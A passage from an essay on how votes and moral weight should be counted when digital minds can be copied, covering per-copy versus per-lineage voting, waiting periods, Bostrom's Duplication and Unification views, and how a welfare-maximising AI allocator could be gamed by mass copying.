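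One way to test a rule is to imagine choosing it without knowing who you will be. The philosopher Jeff Sebo does this in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation, imagining that he could wake up as either a human or an AI system. When some people have copies, the rule you would choose depends on whether you count the minds you might be or the lineages you might belong to. Suppose Ana's lineage has 900 members and nine neighbours have no copies. If you are equally likely to be any of the 909 minds, you have a 99% chance of being an Ana and would want one vote per mind. If you are equally likely to belong to any of the ten lineages, you have a 90% chance of being a neighbour and would want one vote per lineage.

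Per-copy weighting may not be safer for a very cautious chooser who ignores the odds and looks only at the worst position. It gives everyone 1/909 of the vote, while per-lineage weighting gives each Ana only 1/9,000. But a neighbour with 1/909 of the vote has no influence if the 900 Anas agree with each other.

### Twins and children

Sebo compares copies with identical twins. Nobody thinks a twin's suffering matters less because someone else is very similar to her, and he thinks each copy would matter as much as if she were the only one. His interviewer asks whether eight billion copies of one mind should then have as much voting power as everyone else. Sebo agrees that this feels wrong, but he blames a poor fit between the copies' significance and our current institutions.

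The comparison is a strong argument against discounting people because they are alike, since twins who agree about everything still have two votes. It is weaker when applied to copying for influence, because parents can't produce twins by the thousand or choose how they will vote. Sebo also leaves the main problem unsolved, arguing that the institutions should change without specifying how.

Children are a closer comparison in one respect, because they, like copies, did not choose to exist. The law has sometimes penalised them for their parents' behaviour. In *Weber v. Aetna* (1972), the US Supreme Court struck down a Louisiana rule that put some illegitimate children behind legitimate ones when claiming compensation for their father's death. The court considered penalising the child both unjust and ineffective at deterring the parents.

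A copy with a sixth of a vote can make the first complaint, but not always the second. Someone who makes copies to win an election wants the copies' votes, so removing those votes removes her reason to make copies. But Ana made her 2,000 accountants to prepare tax returns and would have made them under any voting rule, so giving them a smaller vote would not have deterred her.

A defender of shared votes might say the rule doesn't penalize copies, because together they keep all the influence their lineage ever had. But a human child gets a new vote at eighteen rather than a share of her parents' votes, and everyone else's influence falls slightly. People accept this partly because births are slow and children often disagree with their parents, and neither has to be true of copies.

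### An underclass with a fraction of a vote

*AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) describes an imaginary AI called Emma, whose mind resembles an ordinary adult's. She is subject to laws and social rules but can't vote, own property or enter into contracts of her own accord. Her maker, OpenMind, doesn't let her form political views, to avoid angering its users.

Ana's copies are better off than Emma, though perhaps not by much. If Ana's 2,000 accountants stayed on after tax season, a fifth of the city's population would share one vote. A party could then propose to make copies work without pay and risk losing only that one vote at the next election.

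Bostrom and Shulman warn that an unusually compliant individual could copy itself to meet demand from employers and so form "an enormous exploited underclass". This makes splitting one vote among copies more worrying. The minds that employers copy most would have the smallest votes, and employers would copy them partly because they rarely complain.

Legal rights could protect copies who have little political power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes a case for letting digital people hold property, make contracts and sue humans who harm them. It also considers a right to leave certain conditions permanently, which would forbid reloading a saved copy of someone who had objected to being run again. The paper warns that some rights could make it easier for digital people to take power. But if digital people have rights without votes, the majority can repeal those rights.

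*Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of experts by Lucius Caviola and Bradford Saad, suggests that protection would be easier to win than political power. The experts predicted that within ten years of the first digital minds, about half of citizens would support basic protection from harm for them, and about a third would support wider civil rights. These are guesses about public opinion on minds that may not exist yet. The survey also lists reasons some digital minds might never demand such rights, including a lack of interest in politics. However, an upload of a politically active human would probably still be interested in politics.

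Another proposal would let digital minds govern their own territories, where they would have full votes, but give them no vote in human territories. This would protect human voters without giving anyone a fraction of a vote. But lineages could still race to outnumber each other in the digital territories, and the Ana who teaches music would have to leave her town to have a say in how she was governed.

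### A full vote later

A less drastic solution is to give copies a share of a vote at first and a full vote later. Once a copy has a full vote, though, her lineage has gained one. The rules below can delay that gain or make it harder to achieve, but they can't remove it.

Making new copies wait twenty years for the vote would discourage anyone in a hurry, because if money earns 5% a year, a benefit that starts in twenty years is worth about 38% as much as one that starts now. The wait would do less to discourage a patient lineage whose copies earned enough to cover their hardware. Suppose Ana makes 20,000 such copies, and 60% of them still agree with her when they get the vote. Her side gains a net 4,000 votes, enough to win any election in which the city's 8,000 other residents oppose her by less than three to one.

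By then, though, it would be hard to call the copies an attack, because they have lived in the city for twenty years and 8,000 of them oppose the person they were copied from. After that wait, much of the objection to their votes no longer applies, but the objection to so many new voters arriving at once still does.

The city could give the vote to, say, 80 waiting copies a year, chosen by lottery. But if every waiting copy had an equal chance, a lineage could improve its odds by adding copies, making the lottery a Tullock contest for 80 places. The city could instead allow each lineage one additional vote every twenty years. That would be slow enough to remove most of the incentive to make copies, but 19,999 of Ana's new copies would still be waiting when the first got her vote.

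The city must also decide whether to measure the 20-year waiting period by a copy's experience or by the calendar. If the law counts experience, a copy running at a thousand times human speed could join the electorate about a week after a fork. If it counts calendar time, the same copy would experience 20,000 years before she could vote. Requiring both would at least stop fast copies from qualifying in a week and slow ones from qualifying with almost no experience.

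The city might instead give a copy a full vote once she had become different enough from her relatives. This fits the objection better than a waiting period, because a copy who changes quickly can claim sooner to be someone else. But a lineage could fake divergence with superficial differences, as it could under the similarity discount. The city could test political opinions, but then a copy would have to disagree with her relatives to earn a full vote. The city might also have to inspect her mind or her ballots.

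An honest copy could fail the test too. If Ana was content with her life and one of her copies stayed content with a similar one, that copy might still have a sixth of a vote after twenty years. The city doesn't apply a test like this to twins.

The person who makes a copy could pay for the copy's full vote, which would at least put the cost on the person who made the decision. Suppose full control of the city's decisions is worth 1,000,000 to Ana and influence is proportional to votes. With 8,000 other voters, a second vote is worth about 125 to her, so she has no reason to pay more than that. But a company that expects to gain 1,000,000,000 from the city's decisions would pay up to about 125,000. If the payment is a bond that the city returns after a year, and money earns 5%, the bond would have to be 2.5 million to cost the company that much.

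Few people could afford such a bond for a copy they made for ordinary reasons. If Ana didn't pay, the music teacher would be left with a sixth of a vote because of Ana's finances. Letting the teacher pay the bond herself later would make it a price for voting.

Of these rules, a waiting period with a limit for each lineage comes closest to treating copies fairly without rewarding mass copying. Most members of a large lineage would still have less than a full say for a very long time, so the rule better suits a society where most people make few copies.

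### Do two identical experiences count twice?

A copy with no vote can still suffer, and an AI can take her suffering into account without asking her opinion. How much weight it should give to the suffering of many copies depends partly on whether identical experiences count separately or as one.

In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) asks whether two brains in exactly the same conscious state produce two streams of experience or only one. He calls the first view Duplication and the second Unification. This question is separate from whether there are two people. Even if all the Anas were one person, that person might be having the same pain twice.

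Bostrom defends Duplication mainly by considering what Unification would permit. Suppose someone is about to copy a brain that is in severe pain. Under Unification, the copy would add no pain, so pain would be no reason against making it. If the universe is infinite, as the cosmological data he cites suggest, every possible human brain state probably exists somewhere already. If so, Unification implies that nothing anyone does can add to the pain or pleasure in the universe.

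He also argues that counting identical experiences only once could undermine our trust in measurements. In an infinite universe, a few observers will measure the wrong temperature for the radiation left over from the Big Bang. We have reason to trust our own reading because far more observers get the right one. If identical experiences count only once, the right and wrong readings may occur equally often, and we lose that reason.

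In *One Self*, Zuboff (1990) imagines two unconscious duplicates who exchange their bodies bit by bit. No single exchange seems to move you across the room, yet by the end you seem to have changed places. Zuboff concludes that the same person has both bodies. Bostrom replies that there could be two streams of experience throughout, whether there is one person or two.

A better argument against Duplication is that it makes experiences too easy to multiply. Bostrom describes a computer that runs a conscious mind on copper wires. Someone splits every component lengthwise and slides insulation between the halves. Once no current can cross, there are two computers, because each half could respond to a different input. If Duplication is right, there are also two streams of experience. Bostrom argues that if the insulation lets signals through at random, there can even be a fractional number of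 streams. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) lists this "slicing problem" among the challenges to the idea that computers could be conscious.

A defender of Duplication can accept this result, since the insulation does create a second independent system. But an AI that distributed resources on this basis would have to give Ana twice the weight because she put insulation in her computer.

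In *Replication Ethics*, Kent (2017) considers whether identical copies of a whole life each count in full. He imagines sealed computers that run the same human life N times, with the same random inputs so that the runs never differ. The runs might be worth about N lives, or they might be worth only about one, because together they make a single life possible in an unusual way.

Some people's intuitions fall in between. *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies*, an online discussion, describes a choice between keeping one of a hundred identical simulations for certain and taking a 1% chance of keeping all hundred. Each simulation has a 1% chance of continuing either way, but some participants prefer the first option because at least one copy is sure to survive. They may have some sympathy for Unification, or believe that a second identical life adds less value than the first. Sebo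 allows that extra copies might add less diversity or rarity to the world, but he thinks each would still matter equally for its own sake.

### Steering an AI without voting

Suppose the city's AI has to spend its surplus on either a park or cheaper computing. The park would give each of nine human neighbours one unit of welfare, and the computing would give each Ana one unit. An AI that maximises total welfare builds the park if there is one Ana and buys the computing if there are ten. The new copies don't have to vote or agree with Ana, because a copy who thinks the park would be fairer still benefits from the computing, and the AI counts that benefit. The risk that copies will be disloyal therefore matters much less here than it does when someone copies themselves for votes.

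Ana needs fewer copies if each one would lose more welfare without the computing, in effect using the threat of harm to them as leverage. If she makes four minds who would each lose three units of welfare without it, their total loss of 12 outweighs the neighbours' gain of nine.

Unification offers little protection against this. It applies only to identical experiences, and Ana can easily make the experiences differ. If each copy sees a different sequence of twenty coin tosses, there can be more than a million distinct copies. An AI that is merely unsure about Duplication is vulnerable even to exact copies. If it gives Duplication a probability p, the expected weight of N identical copies is

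pN + (1 − p).

With p at only 10%, a thousand copies count as about 101 people.

The AI might also make copies itself. Kent points out that copying one scanned brain many times would probably be cheaper than scanning many different people. If a scan costs 1,000 and running each mind costs 100, a budget of 1,100,000 pays for 1,000 different people or 10,990 copies of one. An AI that gave equal weight to every happy life would choose the copies, and people would have reason to compete to be the person it copied.

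Counting only people who already exist would not prevent this if Ana makes her copies before the AI adds up welfare, because it would then have to count them. Shulman and Bostrom discuss such "person-affecting" views, which value improving existing people's lives over creating new happy people. They note that this distinction stops mattering once the new minds exist.

The AI also needs to define what counts as one mind. *Futures with Digital Minds* lists parallel instances of a program, merged memories and copies that run only occasionally as difficult cases. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) avoids some of the philosophical difficulty by defining digital minds by observable traits that seem relevant to whether a system matters morally. This is reasonable for a forecast, but if an AI used these traits to distribute money, people would have a reason to build systems that displayed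 them, whether or not those systems could benefit from it.

Dearnaley's cap of one unit of moral worth per lineage removes the gain from adding copies, but only by discounting each copy's suffering. Suppose there are 1,000 Anas and the AI can relieve either one Ana's agony or a neighbour's headache. If the agony is a hundred times worse but gets a thousandth of the normal weight, it counts for a tenth as much as the headache, so the AI treats the headache. A thief could reduce the weight of Ana's pain in the same way by running 999 stolen copies of her.

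Unification can't justify this discount. If one Ana is in agony and the others are not, her experience occurs only once, so it should get full weight on either view. The best argument for the cap is that it may prevent more suffering than it leaves uncounted, because nobody would make miserable copies to influence an AI that gave them no extra weight. But an employer who copies a compliant worker wants her labour, and would keep making copies whose suffering the AI mostly disregarded.

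Those who would count every copy's suffering in full can reply that the AI doesn't have to give the maker what she wants. If Ana's four minds suffer without cheaper computing, the AI could relieve them at her expense and build the park anyway, so she would lose money by making them. This solution fails if she has no money, or if she has designed the minds so that only the cheaper computing will relieve them. The AI must then either reward her for making them or leave them to suffer.
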